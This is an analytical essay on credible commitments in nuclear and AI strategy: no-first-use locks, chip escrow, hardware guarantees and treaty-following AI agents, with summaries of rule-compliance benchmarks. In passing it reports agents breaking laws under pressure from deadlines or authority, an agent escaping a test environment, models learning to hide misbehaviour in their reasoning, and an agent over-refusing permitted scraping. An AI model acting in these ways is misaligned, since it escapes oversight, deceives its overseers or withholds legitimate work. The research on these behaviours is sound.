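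Long-range missiles navigate mainly by measuring their own acceleration, so an enemy has little outside signal to fake. But they calculate their position from a starting point they receive before launch, and their owner could still make them miscalculate it by entering a false one.

A geofence enforces a stricter promise than no first use, because a missile that can never strike China cannot strike it in retaliation either. An American president who fenced off China would give up deterring it with those missiles. Geofences suit pledges that have no exception for retaliation. For example, China and India promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, and a geofence around those states could enforce that promise. To enforce no first use, the fence would have to be lifted after a certified explosion, which brings back the problem of certification.

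### Locks that already exist

States already lock nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded devices that stop anyone from arming a warhead without authorization. American engineers developed them around 1960, when many US warheads were in Europe near allied troops, and President John F. Kennedy ordered them installed there in 1962. They protect against thieves, rogue officers and allies who might act on their own.

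Patell and Guest cite these links as evidence that credibly locking certain weapons is feasible, but note that the links constrain individuals and leave the military as a whole free to launch. The government that the pledge is supposed to bind holds the codes. A no-first-use lock would need a code that the government could not produce by itself, and no nuclear state has accepted anything like this.

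Even the existing locks have a disputed record. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that the US Air Force set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros until 1977 to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied it. Since Americans have disagreed for decades about whether their own locks worked, a foreign government would want far more than a description of the hardware to trust such a lock.

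Storing warheads apart from missiles can also restrain their use, because preparing to fire would take time and might be visible from space. China and India have traditionally stored most of their warheads this way, but analysts think both are moving away from the practice as they put more missiles on submarines and on higher alert.

### Keeping AI away from nuclear command systems

A state might make a similar pledge about AI, such as not to be the first to use it to attack another country's nuclear command systems. These are the warning sensors, communications and headquarters through which leaders would learn of an attack and order a response. An attack on them could look like the start of a nuclear war even if no nuclear weapon had been launched.

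Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Roughly this kind of attack happened without such a firebreak in May 2025, when India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that the Stockholm institute assessed as probably having nuclear-related roles. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

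"No first AI attack" would be a poor rule for a machine to follow. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a cyber intrusion may stay hidden for months, and its victim may not be able to tell whether the intruder meant to spy or to sabotage, or whether it was an AI agent or a person. A state could always claim that the other side had gone first. A flat ban would be easier to automate. Developers could bar military AI agents from touching listed networks and sites under any circumstances, as a geofence bars a missile from a region.

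Someone would have to list the command bunkers, communication links, satellites and radars involved. Rivals can exchange lists of sensitive sites. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. But those lists cover facilities such as reactors and enrichment plants, while a list of command bunkers and communication links would show anyone who broke the agreement where to strike. Some satellites and radars also serve conventional forces, so an enemy would want to attack them in a conventional war.

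Software is also harder to lock up than a warhead. A state can copy an AI agent in minutes and strip the rule from the copy, or give the job to human hackers. It also cannot be sure that its own agents will respect the boundary. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and accessed external infrastructure. It concludes that assurances about a model's behavior are not enough, and that separate barriers must keep AI tools away from data and functions beyond their role. Such barriers would lower the risk of an accident, but other governments would have little reason to treat them as proof of restraint.

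### Human control over the decision to fire

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Whether an automated commitment breaks that promise depends on what the machine can do. The lock described above allows a weapon to fire only if the state's leaders give the order and the system has certified an explosion. It can block a launch that leaders want, but it cannot launch a weapon without a human order, so it is compatible with the promise. An automatic threat is incompatible with it because the system launches on the certification alone.

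The wording of the promises varies. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly declared that they would maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. That year's US Nuclear Posture Review also committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop." On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress made it US policy that AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

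At the United Nations, 118 states went further on December 1, 2025, by voting for the General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons." Nine states voted against it, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, and 44 abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

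Washington, London and Paris thus voted against a principle close to one they had announced themselves, partly because they did not want a global body to define it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's complaint that a companion resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. It finds the vote on nuclear command consistent with that outlook.

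Since then, the calls have come mostly from those without nuclear weapons. On July 16, 2026, an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and for reviews of how vulnerable nuclear forces are to manipulation by AI. On December 4, at a meeting that no nuclear power attended, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons asked nuclear-armed states to keep their nuclear weapons under human control, as Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports.

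Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient because governments have not agreed on definitions or means of accountability. The European Leadership Network similarly criticizes the statement by Biden and Xi. It argues that decision-makers must at least know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

That last condition is awkward for a no-first-use lock. If the sensors wrongly find no explosion, the weapons will stay locked even if leaders challenge the result. This does not violate the narrow promise of 2024, because no machine has decided to use a weapon. But critics could fairly object that it fails to meet the General Assembly's broader demand, because part of the command system has passed out of human control. Designers might have people from several countries certify the explosion instead,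 but leaders could not overrule those foreigners either.

### What allies would lose

Much of the opposition to no first use comes from countries that rely on another state's nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, NATO expected to be outnumbered in a conventional war in Europe and threatened to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing. In 1982 four former American officials, including former defense secretary Robert McNamara, urged NATO to consider giving up that threat. Four West Germans replied that doing so would make conventional war more likely, and that such a war would destroy their country even if nobody used a nuclear weapon.

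The argument has since spread to Asia, where Japan and South Korea face nuclear-armed neighbors. Allied governments reportedly lobbied against a no-first-use policy when Barack Obama considered one in 2016, and again when the Biden administration reviewed its nuclear policy. The Biden administration rejected the idea in its 2022 review, calling the risk unacceptable because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage to the United States and its allies.

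Supporters of no first use answer that allies want to keep a threat that few people believe. If de Gaulle was right that Washington would not trade New York for Paris, renouncing first use to defend Paris gives up very little. They would rather put the money and effort into conventional defenses, which an ally can count on.

But a doubtful threat can still deter. Suppose an invader would lose a hundred times as much from a nuclear reply as from calling off the invasion. It should not invade if it sees more than a 1 percent chance of such a reply. A spoken no-first-use pledge might lower its estimate only from 5 percent to 2, because it would suspect that a state losing a war might break its pledge. That would still deter it. An automated pledge that it fully believed would lower the estimate to zero, so the nuclear threat would no longer deter it.

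Allies can therefore accept a spoken pledge more easily than an automated one, because they benefit when rivals suspect that the pledge might be broken. Automation would remove that suspicion, which is what a rival such as China would want from it. An American government that automated its pledge would have to replace the lost deterrent with conventional forces and persuade its allies that it had done so. South Korea, where polls regularly find majority support for a national nuclear arsenal, might prefer to build its own weapons, which the American system would not restrict.

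## Binding the leading state not to exploit an AI advantage

A no-first-use lock would restrain weapons that states already have, but governments may also fear a power that no state has yet. A country whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lasting ability to get its way against every rival. A rival that saw this coming might choose preventive war, fighting now for fear of the other side's future power. Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean using such an advantage to threaten rivals' survival, and they ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would never do this.

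### Why a rival might attack first

Suppose China would lose 30 units from a war today and 300 if the United States trampled it later. If China puts the chance of being trampled above one in ten, its expected loss is smaller if it goes to war now. China could reason this way without being aggressive or badly informed. The political scientist Robert Powell showed that an expected shift in power can lead to war even when each side knows everything about the other, because the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its new strength.

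There are reasons to doubt that any state would start a war over AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is still theoretical, and that leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and bombing its data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

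The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at a runaway pace. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

### A short lead and a disputed advantage

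The main obstacle to a decisive advantage is nuclear retaliation. The leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear, which Patell and Guest note would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. AI might help to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build an impenetrable missile defense. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to erase any lead before it matters.

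The best reason for worry is that if AI greatly accelerated science, an adversary might find ways around a deterrent faster than its owner could repair it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a 2025 study of future defenses, notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade.

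Some theorists simply assume that the advantage would be total. In a nuclear standoff, the victim can strike back, so the more destructive a war would be, the more a state must stand to gain before striking first makes sense. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which the loser cannot strike back and waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. In this model, even the prospect of a terrible disaster gives neither side a reason to hold off. The result depends on the assumption of total dominance, which is disputed.

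*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that if AI rapidly improved itself, "a lead of mere months could be decisive." The American lead is a matter of months. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), a US government testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. It had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for models that anyone can download.

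The gap looks small when measured by performance instead of time. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. A small improvement in performance can take months, so both kinds of measure may be right.

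The gap could also widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. These comparisons leave out the models that American companies have not released, which would probably worry Chinese planners most.

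### Two reasons to doubt the promise

Patell and Guest argue that pledging restraint would serve the United States' own interests, because war with a near-equal would do it great harm even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

These proposals mostly concern the government, although private companies build American AI. The government can buy what the companies make, and rivals may see little difference between the companies and the state. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

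A rival has two reasons to distrust an American pledge, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem and the type-shift problem. The power-shift problem is that the United States could become stronger after making the pledge. China might believe that the United States would keep its word today, when breaking it would bring retaliation, but doubt that it would do so once nobody could retaliate.

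The type shift is a change in how much American leaders want to exploit their advantage. Game theorists use "type" for a player's hidden traits. Voters may replace a cautious president with an aggressive one, or a cautious president may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. No American official has ever held that much power, so past conduct is a poor guide. A reputation for restraint, which made China's promises more believable in the islands experiment, may therefore count for less.

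### The pledge as a game

Patell and Guest turn the problem into a game with three steps:

1. The United States makes a pledge and attaches a penalty, m, for breaking it. Its leader may be restrained, with nothing to gain from trampling China, or aggressive, with V to gain. China doesn't know which.
2. China sees the pledge and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c.
3. If China holds off, the United States gains the advantage, and its leader exploits it or refrains. Refraining leaves both sides at 0.

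Let V be 100 and c be 30. If m is 40, an aggressive leader signs the pledge, breaks it and nets 60. China can foresee this, so it learns nothing from the signature. It goes to war if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the leader is aggressive.

If the penalty m is 120, breaking the pledge leaves the same leader with −20, while keeping it gives him 0. He still signs, since refusing would bring a war that leaves him with −30, and then he keeps the pledge. China no longer has to guess what kind of leader it faces. The pledge holds whenever the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it (V ≤ m).

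Signing can reveal a leader's type only in a special case. Suppose an aggressive leader thinks that leaving the advantage unused would let China catch up, and counts this as a loss of 50. If m is 140, he would get −40 from signing and then exploiting the advantage, and −50 from signing and then refraining. He would rather refuse to sign and accept a war, which gives him −30. A restrained leader does not have this fear, so he signs.

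### When the leader pays

Penalties work only if they depend on what the leader does later. Patell and Guest take four kinds of cost from the political scientist Kai Quek. Here is what each does to the aggressive leader, with V at 100 and a cost of 120:

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Result if he exploits | Result if he refrains | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if he breaks the pledge | −20 | 0 | Refrains |
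| Sunk | Now, whatever he does later | −20 | −120 | Exploits |
| Installment | Later, whatever he does | −20 | −120 | Exploits |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if he keeps the pledge | −20 | 0 | Refrains |

A sunk cost does not change the leader's incentive to exploit an AI advantage, because he is 120 poorer whether or not he exploits it and still gains 100 if he does. An installment cost, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, fails for the same reason.

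Paying a sunk cost doesn't prove good intentions either. To avoid a war that would cost 30, a restrained leader would pay up to 30. An aggressive leader would pay up to 130, because avoiding the war also preserves his chance to gain 100. So any cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one.

Sunk costs work better for threats than for promises of restraint. A state that pays to mobilize troops shows that it cares about a dispute, because a state that didn't care would save its money. Paying to signal restraint would reassure China less, because the state that China has most reason to fear also has the most reason to pay for that signal.

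The power shift affects both sides of the condition V ≤ m. AI that made dominance possible would raise V and, by making the state richer, would lower m. If the American economy grew tenfold, losing $1 trillion would hurt about as much as losing $100 billion does now.

To model the type shift, Patell and Guest let p be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before the advantage arrives. China holds off only if p ≤ c/V_B, where V_B is what being trampled would cost China. With the earlier figures of c = 30 and V_B = 300, p can be at most 10 percent. But a penalty of 120 would also deter a newly aggressive leader who stood to gain 100, so the limit on p matters when the penalty is too small to deter the leader who eventually holds power, such as one who values dominance at 150.

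### Relying on voters and Congress

The simplest way for a state to commit itself is a public promise that would embarrass any leader who broke it. Patell and Guest doubt that the embarrassment would be enough to deter a leader. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Foreign governments punish a state that cheats by refusing to deal with it later, but a dominant state might not care. A leader might still prefer presiding over a prosperous and respected country to ruling the world as a tyrant, but China could hardly rely on that.

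Congress could increase the domestic consequences of breaking a pledge by tightening its control over the use of force. The Obama and Trump administrations argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 did not need its approval. New legislation would need careful drafting, because an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill that never passed, for example, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Covert action is another gap, since the president can limit notice to eight senior members of Congress or delay it. Better laws would make breaking a pledge more politically damaging at home, but a president could still ignore them.

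### Escrow

A state could instead place valuable assets in escrow, where an independent third party holds them for the parties to an agreement. The United States would deposit money or equipment, get it back if it kept its pledge, and lose it otherwise. The deposit is a reducible cost that the state pays in advance, so it works even if neither voters nor foreign governments want to punish a breach.

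But if the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait, collect its property and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that its owner can go on using, and AI chips fit this well. The United States could keep a large share of its chips in a country it does not control and run them remotely. If it broke the pledge, the host could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the third party could return the deposit some years after American AI passes an agreed threshold, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

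Setting the size of the deposit is harder. A deposit large enough to outweigh the gains from world dominance would be politically impossible, and one Congress would accept might look trivial after an AI boom. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. But a government willing to dominate China seems unlikely to stop for fear of losing the original Declaration of Independence.

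An aggressive United States could also take its chips back by force. The host might destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on another country, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once. A host that was weak or dependent on Washington would be a poor guardian, and one hostile to Washington might seize the chips even if no one had broken the agreement.

### Automatic degradation

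Patell and Guest also propose a penalty that needs no host. Under automatic degradation, a system that detected an American first strike would lock or destroy important American assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. Their example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centers. Unlike the active shields discussed earlier, which would prevent a forbidden attack, this mechanism would punish the attacker afterwards.

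The closest precedent is the "snapback" procedure in the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If any party to the deal reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted within a set period to continue the relief. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. Governments still had to enforce the sanctions, whereas a power switch wired to a sensor would not need their cooperation.

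An enemy could fool the sensor by faking the signs of an American attack, making the United States disable its own defenses. An emergency override would guard against this, but leaders could also use it to escape the commitment, as they could with an automated threat. The designers could limit the damage from a false alarm by locking assets for a set period instead of destroying them, but this would also reduce the penalty for a real attack.

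The United States could also build new weapons or AI systems without a switch. Patell and Guest suggest that an attempt to build them could itself trigger the penalty, if the mechanism could detect it. They think Washington would be very unlikely to accept such a mechanism today, and they aren't sure that it should.

### Teaching AI systems to respect sovereignty

A less drastic measure would be to train the AI itself to show restraint. Developers publish model specifications, documents that set out how they intend a model to behave, and train the model to follow them. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. Patell and Guest suggest writing that commitment into model specifications, an idea close to treaty-following AI agents. The government could also adopt rules for its own use of AI,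 such as a public process for changing a specification and an audit whenever someone removes a safeguard.

This would be a modest signal, because officials could get around it. A much stronger version would make every American AI system refuse to help with trampling, whoever asked. This would be a foreclosure guarantee, since it would remove the option instead of making it expensive. The alternative is to build AI without the dangerous abilities in the first place. Both approaches have serious weaknesses:

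- Training does not make models refuse reliably. Users often get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply remove its refusals.
- AI that designs better materials or sensors for civilian purposes may also supply the means for a first strike. Blocking all such research would give up much of what makes AI valuable.
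- Today's models help to build their successors, and a successor might not refuse. Each model would have to insist that the next one carry the same guarantee.
- China would have to confirm that the guarantee was real and that the United States had no secret models without it.

A guarantee that passed from model to model would also be dangerous if it worked. Developers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this mechanism would, by design, make correction harder. The same technique could lock in bad principles.

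### Guarantees in the chips

Rules built into hardware would be harder to strip out than rules in software. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an AI chip with a second processor that monitors and can restrict what the chip does. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both and disable the chip if someone tried to break in. The chips could, for instance, block the training of a model above a certain size unless it passed safety checks. New rules would take effect only if all or most of the participating states had signed them cryptographically. Washington could not rewrite the rules alone, so they would be much harder to override than rules in any system that American officials controlled.

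Every state would look for a way around the guarantee, and would suspect others of hiding one in the design. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor for every device, which would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors could also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand and a state had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of them.

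A state might also stockpile ordinary chips or make new ones without the guarantee. A single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model. In the worst case that Aarne and Petrie consider, a state secretly breaks the protection on many chips and then refuses to sign any update that would repair it, so that only that state is free of the rules.

Hardware also cannot detect the purpose it is used for. A chip steering a drone can barely detect that it is doing so, let alone whether the drone carries packages or bombs. A ban on research that might undermine nuclear deterrence would be even harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to monitor nearly all of a country's science. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that the technology might need "several years" of development.

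### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States will struggle to make its restraint credible if rivals are sure that it will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. In that case, only a combination of major policy changes and technical breakthroughs might be enough. They think the task is much easier if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States would gain it or abuse it.

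With the earlier numbers, if China is certain that the United States will get the advantage, American measures have to bring the chance of abuse below 10 percent. But China might think there is only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it. The measures then only have to bring the chance that the United States would abuse it below 40 percent, because half of half of 40 percent is 10 percent. Several weak measures together might achieve that. The pledge also may not have to last forever if China expects to catch up.

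This is a reasonable argument for starting with modest measures, such as diplomacy, better laws and sovereignty clauses in model specifications. But some of these measures could reduce China's uncertainty. Patell and Guest warn that special rules for AI-derived weapons might lead rivals to think such weapons were near, and so cause the fear the rules were meant to calm. They also worry that once the United States had a reliable way to bind itself, adversaries might coerce it into promises it should not make.

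### Balance of power, or no superintelligence

Some strategists would rather prevent an AI advantage than trust a state not to exploit it. Patell and Guest quote Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Hendrycks and others prefer to preserve a balance of AI capabilities. Aarne and Petrie list ways to do this, including limits on the computing power that goes into a model, compulsory sharing of the best models, mutual vetoes over new training runs, and a joint international project.

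They also explain why a state that is behind might refuse a pledge of restraint even if it believed the pledge. The two sides can only ban threatening technologies they can foresee. By the time an unforeseen one appeared, the lagging state would be too weak to demand a new agreement. It would do better to use its existing military and economic leverage early to insist on a balance of power. The leading state would prefer a pledge not to threaten others, which would let it keep most of the benefits of being ahead. A balance would also be hard to maintain. If both sides accepted a cap on model size, the one with more computing power could still run more AI researchers to find better methods.

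Others propose that no state build superintelligence. Under the first article of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, the parties would neither develop it nor obstruct reasonable efforts to stop states outside the agreement from doing so. The drafters want the agreement to be stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they think even one breakout would be too many.

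Such a ban largely avoids the power-shift problem, because states would make the promise while they could still punish each other for breaking it. It would also address the danger, raised by Rendall and colleagues, that a race could end with superintelligent AI escaping human control. Restraint would not address this danger, because a pledge by the American government would not bind an AI that no longer obeyed the government. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race.

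## AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

The locks and chips described so far enforce simple rules, such as no launch until a nuclear explosion has occurred. But most treaties are written in ordinary language and cover conduct that no lock could detect. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes binding the AI agents that will do a growing share of a state's work. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, for instance by searching networks or writing software. A treaty-following agent would obey its government's orders unless doing so would breach a designated treaty.

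### Where the idea came from

The proposal adapts law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues developed for domestic law in *Law-Following AI* (2025). A law-following agent is loyal to the person or body it works for but refuses to break the law for them. The case for such agents is strongest when they work for governments. A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse it on principle or for fear of prison, or leak it to the press, but an AI agent trained only to do what its government wants would do none of these things. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues favor preventing illegal government acts over punishing them, because lawsuits and prosecutions are weak checks on governments, whose officials may have immunity or receive pardons.

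O'Keefe had earlier linked the idea to commitments in a blog post, *Law-Following AI 3*. He imagined two companies that agree to split the profits from advanced AI. One company's agent could secretly earn money elsewhere and send it directly to the shareholders, depriving the partner of its share. A partner that foresaw this would not sign. O'Keefe suggested that both companies use only law-following agents, let a neutral inspector check them in confidence, and resolve any ambiguity in the agreement in favor of tighter limits.

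Even if a government means to keep its word, its AI agents may break a treaty because they calculate that doing so helps the government. Rivals cannot tell whether the government gave the order, and Maas and Olasunkanmi expect them to assume it did. The government then struggles to make believable promises, whether or not international law holds it responsible for what its agents do.

### One order, step by step

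Suppose two states have agreed not to carry out cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure, and an annex to their treaty lists power grids. An officer orders an agent to probe the rival's grid for weaknesses. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a procedure in which the agent reasons through the law in writing before it acts. Applied to this order, it might go as follows:

1. **Spot the problem.** The agent finds that the annex covers the grid. It now has to decide whether probing counts as an attack.
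2. **Read the text.** The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties tells interpreters to give words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. In ordinary use an attack does damage, and looking around does not. But if the preamble says that the parties want to free each other from the fear of sudden blackouts, secret access to the grid's controls would defeat that purpose.
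3. **Look further.** The agent checks how both states have applied the clause since signing it and, if the meaning is still unclear, the records of the negotiations. Suppose the treaty also set up a tribunal, which has ruled that secretly entering a control system is an attack but that scanning it from outside is not.
4. **Weigh the risk.** The treaty might tell agents to accept no more than a 5 percent chance of a breach. The agent puts the chance at 2 percent for an outside scan and 90 percent for breaking in.
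5. **Act or refuse.** The agent runs the outside scan, refuses to break in and tells the officer why. It might offer to test the state's own grid for the same weaknesses.

A full legal analysis before every action would be slow and expensive. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could use rules of thumb for routine work, reuse earlier rulings, and save the full analysis for doubtful cases.

An AI agent that refuses to break a treaty works like other automated commitments, with the treaty as its rule. The agent reads its own orders instead of using sensors, and refuses those that would break the treaty instead of triggering an actuator. The barrier to override is whatever stops the government from retraining or replacing the agent.

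### What it offers that inspection does not

To learn whether a state was ordering attacks on power grids, inspectors would have to see its orders, which few governments would allow. Arms control agreements have failed before because of this conflict between transparency and security. With treaty-following agents, inspectors could check the agents instead of their missions. If every unit used the same certified model, a rival could examine that model without learning what any unit was doing with it.

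The agents could also close loopholes by reading a treaty in light of its purpose, where a lawless agent would search it for gaps that helped its government. Because agents can consult very long documents, negotiators could write far more detailed treaties, with provisions for particular military bases, undersea cables or data centers. But diplomats might fail to agree on such detail, and longer texts can contain more contradictions.

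Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that the proposal replaces one inspection problem with another. Each state would need proof that the other's deployed model is the certified one and has not been altered since. Inspectors could compare its weights with those of the approved version. Agents could also work through a certified server that spot-checks their legal judgments against those of an independent agent. New versions appear often, and each would need checking unless every model passed the rule on to the next. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that having models pass on the rule might require giving them dangerous amounts of access and authority.

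### How agents behave when told to break a rule

AI systems can already apply a good deal of international law. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, where law students argue before a mock International Court of Justice. The arguments earned average to superior scores, although judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organization. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models' compliance with the law of armed conflict in 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92 percent, while a small model designed to run on ordinary devices scored 31 percent. Even the best models sometimes misjudged whether an attack was proportionate.

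Models also tend to refuse to assist in blatant crimes. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment that gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of humanitarian law, such as targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the time. But the paper calls this ability brittle, and models do worse when the illegality is less obvious or someone in authority gives the order.

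The newest test concerns a mundane rule. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, told six agents to scrape (automatically copy) the home pages of 1,626 popular websites that forbid it. They varied the instructions and measured how often each agent held back:

| Agent | Given the site's rules and a warning that it must legally comply | Told to ignore the site's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 99.7% |
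| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 13.8% | 1.7% |

When the instructions did not mention rules, five of the six models almost never held back, and Grok held back 11 percent of the time. Claude's near-perfect score in the last column is misleading because it also refused 98.5 percent of the time when told to ignore the rules of 269 sites that did not forbid scraping. It was apparently reacting to the suspicious instruction rather than to the sites' terms. Such an agent would refuse to break a treaty, but it would also refuse much that the treaty permits.

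In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested 12 models as a company's purchasing assistant. The models' instructions included a state regulation requiring certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the regulation was worded as a command and nothing else interfered, ten of the 12 complied every time. Mentioning a small, unlikely fine cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100 to 34 percent, apparently because the model treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. Authorization from a manager or a cost-cutting policy from the board also led many models to break the rule.

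Deadlines reduced compliance the most. When the regulation was worded as information, the fine was small and an employee said the purchase was urgent, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time. Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked, but under the same pressure only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to full compliance. A military agent would constantly receive urgent orders from people with authority over it.

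Models also differ widely from one another. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive tells agents to destroy evidence of fraud and violence. Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, while Amazon's Nova 2 always obeyed. In *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), agents chose images for commercial projects, with legal alternatives always available. Telling them not to worry about licenses made open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, break copyright more often, but had less effect on proprietary models. This matters because a government running agents on its own secret networks might well choose open-weight models.

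These tests measure how models behave by default. None used an agent trained to follow a particular treaty, and such training might help a lot. But the testers could only change the instructions, whereas a government could also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider today's agents too unreliable for direct use in their scheme.

Okamoto and colleagues found that in 96 percent of violations, the agent's answer openly mentioned the rule it was breaking, which could help inspectors. But an agent's stated reasoning is not always its real reasoning. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite an experiment in which models correctly described how to identify customary international law but had not used that method to reach their own answers. Other experiments found that penalizing models for misbehavior in their written reasoning can teach them to hide the misbehavior.

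### Is a refusal a real barrier?

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, argue that asking a model to check its own conduct is "merely advanced prompt engineering." A model that usually refuses may sometimes attack instead. They would rely on access controls, like the separate barriers the European Leadership Network recommends, because these work whatever the agent concludes about the law.

Maas and Olasunkanmi present the written legal check as the simplest way to build such an agent today, without claiming it is the best. It can also be combined with access controls, which could block connections to every grid on the treaty's list. The agent would then use its legal judgment in cases the list does not cover, such as an attack on a company that supplies the grid's software.

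### Giving the order to someone else

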